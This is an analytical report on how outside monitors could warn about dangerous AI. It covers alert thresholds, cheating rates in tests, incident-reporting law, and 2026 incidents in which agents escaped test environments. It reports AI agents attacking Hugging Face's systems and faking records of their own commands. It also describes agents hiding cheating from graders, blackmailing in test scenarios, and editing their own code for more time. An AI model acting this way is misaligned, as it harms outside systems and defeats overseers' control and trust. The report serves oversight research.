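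The GitHub incident and the summer's break-ins happened during tests but reached real systems. They are good evidence that models can deceive people and overstep limits when the targets are real, but weaker evidence of how often a model will do this for an ordinary customer, which is what Summerfield and colleagues wanted researchers to measure.

### The Lemoine effect

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, names a broader problem after Lemoine. According to the site, the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI first, and too early, so others correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology improves enough to make the concern reasonable, people have learned to ignore it.

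In the Lemoine effect, unlike the cry-wolf effect, a mistake discredits the whole subject, so a careful monitor could face disbelief because of a stranger's mistake years earlier. K covers only lost trust in the monitor that made the mistake. The person who raised the early alarm suffers little from the wider loss of credibility and has little reason to take it into account.

As evidence, the website lists early signs that led to no response, such as when an experimental AI scientist built by the Japanese company Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. The website acknowledges that these incidents were small and the systems weak, so people may have ignored them for that reason rather than because of earlier alarms. Evidence for the Lemoine effect would have to show that people would have responded more strongly if nobody had raised the subject before.

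Two of the cases count against the strong version of the claim. After the Mythos warning, German banks consulted the authorities and the Bank of England stepped up its testing of AI risks, which suggests that the GPT-2 episode had not led people to ignore developers who withhold a model. Skeptics cited GPT-2, but that didn't prevent a response. AI sentience, the subject Lemoine raised, also regained some credibility. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on AI welfare in 2024, and in 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations.

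A weaker version could still be true, in which people want more evidence the next time after an early alarm. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same new alert, such as one about a model escaping its test environment. Beforehand, one group would read about an old false alarm on the same subject, a second would read about an old false alarm on a different AI danger, and a third would read about neither. If only the first group took the new alert less seriously than the third, that would support the Lemoine effect. If the first two groups both did, the effect would extend to warnings about AI in general. A fourth group could read about the old false alarm together with an explanation of what had changed since, to test whether a monitor can restore trust that somebody else's false alarm had reduced.

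## Which AI behaviors should trigger an alert

The warnings about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos concerned what a model could do, and the blackmail warning concerned how often models misbehaved in a test. A monitor could issue an alert based on either kind of evidence, on a single serious event outside a test, or on a change in a standing condition, which is a continuing harm or risk with no clear beginning or end. The break-ins of 2026 are useful for comparing these triggers because OpenAI and Anthropic later published enough dates to show roughly when each trigger would have led to an alert.

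### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | A model completes a simulated attack on a company network | The model may never do this unless someone asks |
| Rate of bad behavior in tests | A model cheats in more than 5% of test runs | The rate depends on the tests, and the model may recognize them |
| Single event outside a test | A model breaks into a real company's systems | Some harm has usually happened already, and somebody has to notice it |
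| Change in the rate of a standing condition | The share of chatbot users showing signs of psychosis rises by half | Often only the developer can measure the normal rate |

A capability score works best for misuse risks, where a person supplies the harmful intent. But once one frontier model crosses a capability threshold, later and competing models usually cross it too. A monitor that issued an alert each time would soon be warning about nearly every new frontier model.

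The score can also be wrong. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations describes how a model can cheat and get credit for an ability it hasn't shown, or refuse a task and hide an ability it has. Cheating can raise scores a lot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

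A rate of bad behavior in tests comes closer to measuring what a model tends to do, but models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Claude Opus 4, for example, blackmailed the fictional executive far more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real. If the alert threshold fell between those two rates, whether the model triggered an alert would depend on how convincing the scenario was. A model can also behave worse when it believes a situation is fictional. In the hacking tests behind Anthropic's incidents, the testers told Claude that it had no internet connection, so it had less reason to be careful with systems that turned out to be real.

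The instructions and software around a model also affect how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal setup. A rate measured without that setup would greatly exaggerate the danger to ChatGPT users, but one measured with it would have given little warning of what the models did in OpenAI's research environment.

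An event outside a test is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model can do the harmful thing and did it. An event belongs in this category if its effects reach real people or outside systems, even if the model was being tested at the time. The monitor still has to define which events are serious enough to trigger an alert. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier rated 121 of the 3,607 complaints it had collected as severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and an alert for each severe one would quickly tire people out.

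A better threshold would be a behavior that almost never happens. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which dates from before the summer's break-ins became public, included 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. None of those agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. If an agent did either, that would be a good reason for an alert.

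When a problem is ongoing, the monitor needs to look for changes in it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT users in distress. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Issuing the same alert every week would be pointless, but a monitor could issue one if the share stayed above 0.10% for four weeks, which would mean roughly 200,000 more people.

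This trigger could catch a new model version that made things worse, but 500,000 people in distress would count as normal. It would also miss a doubling in the number of people affected if the number of users doubled too. Some of these people would have had the same problems without ChatGPT, so even a real increase wouldn't prove that the model was responsible. If OpenAI improved its method of detecting distress, the share could rise even if nobody's health had changed.

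### How a cheating rate depends on the test

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how hard it is to set an alert threshold based on how often a behavior occurs. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

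Suppose a monitor issues an alert when a model cheats in more than 5% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash is far above that threshold, but Claude Opus 5.5 is close to it, at 4.1%. The confidence interval for that figure is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the threshold.

A simplified example shows where an interval like this comes from. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but not how many variants there were. With one variant per scenario there would be 125 runs. (The real number must be higher, because no whole number of runs out of 125 gives 62.8%.) If a model cheats in 5 of the 125, its rate p is 4%, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

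p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

= 0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/125)

= 0.04 ± 0.034

or about 0.6% to 7.4%. This formula is rough when there are so few cases of cheating. A more accurate one, the Wilson interval, gives 1.7% to 9.0%. Either way, 125 runs can't settle whether the model is above a 5% threshold. To reduce the margin to one percentage point, the monitor would need about 1,500 runs.

More runs make the measured rate of cheating more precise only for the scenarios the monitor has already chosen. Suppose all five cases of cheating came from one scenario, and the model always cheats in that scenario and never in the other 24. If the designers had left that scenario out, the rate would have been 0%. If they had added another like it, the rate would have been 2 in 26, or 7.7%, and the monitor would have issued an alert. Running every scenario a thousand times would not change any of these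 figures.

Audits of hacking tests show the same sensitivity. The US standards institute, NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts in the new experiment. Part of the gap comes from what each percentage counts, since Kouremetis's figure falls to about 15% as a share of all attempts. Instructions that banned cheating in detail reduced one measure of it from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

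Evaluators can also miss cheating. NIST described its figures as what its tool had detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may overlook some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting known shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. An agent that takes any other shortcut could still escape notice.

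A monitor could make a rate trigger more dependable by fixing the scenarios in advance and comparing each model with its predecessor on the same set. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios resemble real work. For an alert about a specific model, a large jump in the rate on an unchanged test would be better evidence than a rate slightly above a round-number threshold.

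### A framework for sorting incidents

Rates are of little use when a monitor has to decide what to do about one event. Gomez and colleagues designed a flowchart for such cases that sorts AI incidents by eight criteria. They borrowed parts of it from other fields, including WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is that? |
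| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
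| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing the incident require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? |

The assessment has three possible results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination. "Alert" means governments should share information or offer help, which is different from a public alert. "Discard" means no international response is needed. An incident that meets criterion 3 goes straight to "escalate", even if nobody has been harmed yet. Other incidents generally need to cause severe harm and spread across borders. Criterion 4 lets assessors judge many small incidents by their total harm.

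The researchers tried the procedure on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualized deepfakes with xAI's Grok | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
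| A pro-Russian network seeded chatbots' training data with propaganda | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot; AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

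The exercise helps find gaps in the rules but provides little evidence about accuracy. The researchers chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, with no independent standard for the right answer. They included hardly any alarming events that proved harmless, so we can't estimate a false alarm ratio. Most cases involved people misusing AI or harm building up among users. Only the coding agent may have misbehaved without instruction, and nobody identified its operator or the underlying model.

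Two of the escalations, for the deepfakes and the psychological harm, seem to depend more on judgment than on the written rule. Both passed the severity test once the researchers combined many small cases, but neither met the severity scale's numbers for level 4 in any single category of harm. Each reached level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no method for adding those up. An assessor who followed the scale strictly might have routed both incidents differently.

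### Why reporting rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four faults in how the rules are written, all present in both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The most important for AI behavior is that the rules often apply only after harm is confirmed. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does next. As the researchers read SB 53, the theft is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury or property damage. In the AI Act, all four kinds of "serious incident" require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights.

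The researchers found only one trigger in either law that applies before anyone is harmed: SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer then has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public wouldn't be warned even if developers fully complied.

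The European reporting duty that Gomez and colleagues discuss, Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents, defined the same way, without undue delay. A voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

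Rules also tend to apply to each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour, but no single image would have met a threshold for catastrophe. EU rules avoid this problem by requiring banks to count together computer failures that share a root cause.

Some thresholds are too vague or too high to be useful. A developer can't easily program its systems to detect an "infringement of obligations under Union law". SB 53 has clear numbers for casualties and damage, but a breach that harmed 10,000 people could fall well short of both. The banking rules again fall in between, with thresholds that include 100,000 affected clients, an outage of 24 hours and €100,000 in losses.

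Most rules assume that harm comes in separate events. If psychological harm from chatbots is always present in many countries, a rule about severe cross-border harm is triggered either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring the rate of harm and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's "risk factors" and the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measured in 1.5 million conversations overlap, but nobody can compare or add them.

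Better triggers help only if the people responsible for using them have the necessary information. Developers usually see the early signs of danger but have the least reason to report them, and a victim may see the harm without knowing which model caused it. Both happened in July 2026.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system without permission | Anthropic finds out in August |
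| May 26 | OpenAI agents have gained forbidden internet access from their test environment | An internal OpenAI team, at around this date |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
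| July 9–13 | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face detects and stops the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19 | A new security alert points to unusual activity by OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
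| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents | The public |
| August 4 | AISI discloses an incident in its own test of Claude Mythos 5 | The public |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the incident from January | The public |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to a hacking test. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from July 9 to July 13 and reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. OpenAI says the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

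Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this the next day and described the findings as preliminary (OpenAI, 2026).

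OpenAI therefore had at least three earlier warning signs, 44, 12 and 4 days before the attack began. The responders on June 27 knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to exchange messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why those messages mattered on July 5 and 6. It acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

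These signs were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight, because a hacking test is expected to produce suspicious network activity. Nobody has published a count of similar signs that led to no incident. The account of May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, focused mostly on July 7 to July 13.

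Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 past test runs. They occurred between April and July, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic traced them to six runs, four of which reached the same organization. In these cases, an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet.

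That review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and they contained the January incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

AISI's GitHub incident was a separate case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI disclosed two more cases of models escaping tests, one involving a break-in at a real website.

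### When each trigger would have gone off

| Trigger | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | April | April, after the January incident |
| Rate of bad behavior in tests | Probably not before the attack, using public figures | Almost certainly never |
| Single event, reported privately by the developer | May 26 at the earliest | July at the earliest for three, August for the fourth |
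| Single event, known to the public | July 16, with the attacker unknown | July 30 and September 9 |
| Change in a standing condition | No usable baseline | No usable baseline |

**Capability score.** In April, more than two months before the real attack, GPT-5.5's results on the simulated network attack would have met the threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed. But Mythos Preview met it in the same month, and a monitor could not have predicted from either result which company's agents would break out, or when. An outside monitor would also have needed OpenAI's permission to test its unreleased research model. An alert in April would have been correct and early, but too general to be much use to Hugging Face.

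**Rate of bad behavior in tests.** OpenAI reviewed its records only after the attack, and found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the incident. A rate trigger inside the company might have caught this in time. Outsiders had less information. NIST's figure of 0.3% would have reassured them, and Kouremetis published the much higher figure on July 29.

Anthropic's incidents were too rare to trigger any plausible rate threshold. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. A monitor running the same mixture of tests would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of detecting at least one break-in. The rate could be much higher in environments that really had an internet connection, but nobody knew in advance which ones had it.

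A rule triggered by a single instance of unauthorized internet access would have applied to OpenAI around May 26, six weeks before the attack. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, the access could have counted as a loss of developer control, which requires escalation without waiting for harm. A rule that covered only damage outside the company would not have applied until July.

Neither existing law clearly required an earlier report. There were no known deaths or injuries, so SB 53 could apply only through its provision on deception. OpenAI found that the agents had tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, but found little sign that they had tried to fool human reviewers. Lawyers could argue over whether that was enough to trigger the provision. If it was, and if the 15-day reporting period began on July 20, OpenAI could have waited until August 4 to report.

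**Change in a standing condition.** This trigger would not have helped, because the break-ins were separate events and no developer published a regular count of agents overstepping their limits. The public collection of user complaints could show a rise, but it depends on who posts and how many people use agents. The shares of minor and severe complaints depend less on the number of users, but they would also change if people started reporting more trivial cases.

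These dates are a reason to base public alerts on a single event and to set a lower threshold for private reports. A developer should have to tell the monitor within a day if a model gets unauthorized internet access, takes control of a system it was not supposed to control or disables its monitoring. The monitor should issue a public alert if a model has reached someone else's systems and may still be active. Capability scores could help the monitor decide which models to watch most closely.

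The attack met the conditions for a public alert on July 16. OpenAI did not stop the hacking tests until it investigated the July 19 alert, so its agents could have attacked someone else in the meantime. A provisional alert could have told other platforms to check for similar activity and replace exposed passwords, even though nobody could yet name the model. If OpenAI had reported its earlier problems privately, the monitor would have had an obvious company to call on July 16, and OpenAI might have matched the attack to its agents within a few hours instead of on July 20.

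A reporting duty would not have helped with Anthropic's January incident, because the company didn't know about it for seven months. To catch such cases, rules would also have to require developers to search their test records regularly and check that the search covers every run that might have had internet access. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and it missed some. If the company had kept a list of every environment that connected to the internet as the tests ran, it might have found the missing runs sooner.

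## What makes an outside monitor believable

A provisional alert on July 16 would have helped other platforms only if their operators had believed it. The operators could not have checked the evidence in the first few hours, so they would have had to decide whether to trust the source. OpenAI and Anthropic often warn about AI, and many people discount those warnings because both companies sell AI products. An outside monitor has no product to sell, but it usually gets its evidence from the companies it watches, on terms those companies set.

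### Competence, access, independence and track record

A credible monitor has the skill to run and interpret tests, access to the relevant evidence, and a track record of statements that held up. It is also independent, meaning that nobody with a stake in the result can influence what it publishes.

A monitor can be independent of an AI company but lack the access it needs to confirm its findings. The Next Web reported that AI agents seem to have used a wiki to share ways around restrictions. About half of the accounts had names that implied ties to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Nobody needed OpenAI's permission to examine or publish this evidence. But anyone can name an account after a company, and many other customers use the same cloud. The way the accounts coordinated was more persuasive than their names,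 but only OpenAI had the logs that could have settled whether the accounts were connected to it.

OpenAI's own investigators, by contrast, have excellent access but no independence. Even a respected monitor's competence can also be in doubt. METR is best known for a graph showing that AI models can complete longer and longer tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argued that almost two thirds of one set of tasks behind the graph posed some risk of contamination, and that models' training data contained solutions to about a third. A model that has memorized an answer looks more capable than it is. This criticism casts more doubt on METR's measurements of ability than on its account of what a model did in a particular incident.

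A long track record can partly make up for a monitor's other weaknesses. Most people in Hawaii can't judge a tsunami center's wave models, but they can remember what happened after the last warning. No AI monitor has issued enough public alerts to be judged on its record.

### Why people discount developers' warnings

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that America's most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, examined what the companies stood to gain. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the warnings let them present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market. Midterm elections were also close, and experts and former government evaluators thought the companies wanted to set the terms of their own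 oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracted from existing dangers such as military uses of AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) added that the labs had given such warnings for years while their business grew enormously.

Companies can also mislead people without exaggerating any danger. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, said that developers' published safety tests may not represent how they run their models internally, where some safeguards are off. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he told reporters (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

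Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the labs "lousy messengers" but thought it would be foolish to ignore them. The best argument for listening is that people rarely make claims that hurt their own interests unless the claims are true.

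The strength of that argument depends on how much more likely the company was to issue the particular warning if the danger was real than if it wasn't. Suppose an official initially sees a 5% chance of a serious danger. A general statement that a company's models are frighteningly powerful also advertises them, so the company might make it 80% of the time if the danger is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. The official's estimate should then rise only to about 9.5%. An admission that the company's own safeguards failed is embarrassing and could drive away customers. If the corresponding figures for an admission are 40% and 2%, the estimate should rise to about 51%.

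By this standard, OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face deserves a lot of weight, but less than it otherwise would, because Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to law enforcement, so the facts would probably have come out anyway. A pause in training deserves weight because it is expensive, but outsiders can't easily check how complete it is.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests why a company might keep building a technology it really fears, though skeptics often say such a company would stop. In its model, each lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk that its speed adds. Three racing labs get through the "takeoff" period, when AI advances very quickly, in 18 months, while a common rule limiting research would stretch it to 69 months. If one lab holds back alone, the others don't slow down.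 A lab could therefore sincerely want a rule for everyone and still see little point in stopping by itself. The model doesn't show that any real company is sincere, since a company might also want rules because they would burden its rivals.

Too much suspicion can discourage honest disclosure. In July, OpenAI published a candid report on a misaligned internal model that it had taken offline. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that the company kept the report off its official account because it worried that people would take it for self-promotion.

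### Two rival labs with private warnings

Rivals have reason to distrust a developer's warning, because they would fall behind if they slowed down for nothing. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, analyzes two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper finds that labs set their risk thresholds too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

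A simple example with invented numbers, which are not the paper's, shows how this can happen. Suppose a disaster would cost each lab 100 units. A safety project costs 5 and removes half of the risk, so the risk disappears if both labs run one. A lab that runs the project alone also falls behind, losing 20 units that its rival gains. If the chance of disaster is 20%, lab A's expected costs are:

| | Lab B runs the project | Lab B does not |
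|---|---|---|
| **Lab A runs the project** | 5 | 35 |
| **Lab A does not** | −10 (a gain) | 20 |

Lab A does better without the project whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Neither acts, and each faces an expected cost of 20 when both could have paid 5. In general, if p is the chance of disaster, the project saves lab A 50p and costs it 5 plus 20 in competitive position. It will act only if

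50p > 25, or p > 50%

If the two labs could make a binding agreement, both would gain from acting whenever 100p > 5, or p > 5%.

The paper calls its result a hysteresis trap, meaning that how labs respond now depends on their history. In the example, labs with no competitive position to lose would act when the evidence reaches 10%, but once they are racing, they don't act until it reaches 50%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a limited AI disaster might convince everyone that the danger was greater than they had thought, but would do little to slow the race unless it changed what the labs stood to win or lose, for example through new liability rules. An outside monitor that wants two developers to slow down should therefore also warn a government that can bind both of them.

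The ICML paper's other main result concerns selective disclosure, in which a lab shares evidence in a way that makes the danger look worse. Suppose lab A shows one alarming result from the hypothetical test used earlier (90% of dangerous models caught, 5% of safe ones flagged) to lab B, which had put the chance of danger at 5%. If B knows that A ran only one test, its estimate should rise to about 49%. But if A may have run ten tests and shown only the worst result, B's estimate should rise only to about 12%, because ten independent tests would flag a safe model at least once about 40% of the time. If B can't tell how many tests A ran, it will discount the result even when A has been honest.

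According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to being able to check the evidence for itself. A lab has less reason to exaggerate if its rival will soon find out. If a successful exaggeration gains a lab 20 units and getting caught loses it 60, exaggerating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. A rival that is years behind can't run the same experiment, so it has to take the warning on trust.

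Easier checking has drawbacks, though. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes a related model in which a firm that can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped may wait for proof before stopping itself. If trust is moderate, more transparency can at first make an early stop less likely, and it helps only once detection is fast enough. Evidence about a danger may also reveal how advanced the lab's models are. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that learning about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk.

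A monitor that both labs trusted could avoid some of these problems. It could examine lab A's evidence in private, count the tests that found nothing, and tell lab B whether the warning was fair without revealing how A's model works. But lab A would have to let the monitor see everything.

### The terms of METR's investigation

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face is a good test of how much an outsider can see. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called on AI companies in late July to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings. On July 29, METR agreed with OpenAI on a narrower investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

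The agreement listed seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behavior. OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation.

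Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's account of those visits shows how much depended on access:

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | The investigators couldn't draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | A later check found that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
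| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The records covered a little over 90% of activity on the agents' message board |

The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had faked records of their own commands. This mattered because anyone judging the incident from transcripts needs to know whether the agents altered them. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a report published after the first visit would have left them out.

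METR could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers had no access either. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though instances of that model made up the other 5% of the attackers. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no specific sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

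OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It cut the number of verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, from more than a hundred in METR's private report. After several rounds of feedback from OpenAI, METR corrected errors and also changed the report's emphasis and tone. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR published its report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own, which METR had not seen beforehand.

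METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged in a footnote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* should be called independent. One said it was not independent in any sense, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their evidence proved incomplete. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* makes the broader complaint that labs control what outsiders may evaluate and how the results are presented.

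The report is good evidence about what the agents did during the week it covered. It contains much that OpenAI would probably have preferred to leave out, including the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack. It is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were sound or that the problem was limited to that week, because METR had agreed not to examine either question. A reader who saw only the words "independent investigation" could easily miss these limits.

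AI companies have had varying control over what METR publishes about their models. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

### Who pays METR

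Most of METR's funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. Britain's AISI also funds it, and a contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding. She listed this and the free model access as examples of conflicting incentives.

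Many people who give money to study AI risk already think the risk is large, so a monitor that found little danger year after year might struggle to keep their support. METR names its main donors but doesn't say on the same page how much each gave. *Our funding*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Knowing the amounts lets a reader see whether a monitor could afford to lose its biggest supporter.

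### A government institute and a commercial tester

| | METR, in this case | Government institute | Commercial tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the scope | METR and OpenAI, by agreement | The institute, though developers may have to volunteer the model | The developer, as client |
| What it can see | Selected records, no access to the main model | Models that developers submit, and sometimes classified intelligence | Whatever the client provides |
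| Who can influence the text | OpenAI | The institute's own government | The client |
| Who pays | Donors, plus free model access from OpenAI | Taxpayers | The client |

A government institute doesn't need developers' money, but it needs politicians' support. In May 2026, the White House was preparing an order for voluntary government tests of frontier models for up to 90 days before release. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called Trump to warn that it would slow innovation and help China, and the order did not go ahead then, according to X-Risk Daily, which cited *The Washington Post*. Trump signed an order for government review within weeks, but has since called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX". CAISI, the US testing institute, is part of his administration, so it might find it hard to issue an alert that contradicted him. People might also wonder whether its silence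 meant that it had found no problem.

AISI disclosed the GitHub incident that happened during its own test, a point in its favor that few monitors can match. But AISI helps fund METR, so if either endorses the other, that should count for a little less than agreement between two unconnected organizations.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in CrowdStrike, a commercial security firm, to validate its key findings and suggest improvements. Such a firm probably knows more about tracing intruders than METR does. It can also start quickly, because the client wants its help and will hand over sensitive records. However, a security firm that publicly embarrassed its clients would soon lose business. Confirming a client's findings also doesn't involve deciding whether the public needs a warning.

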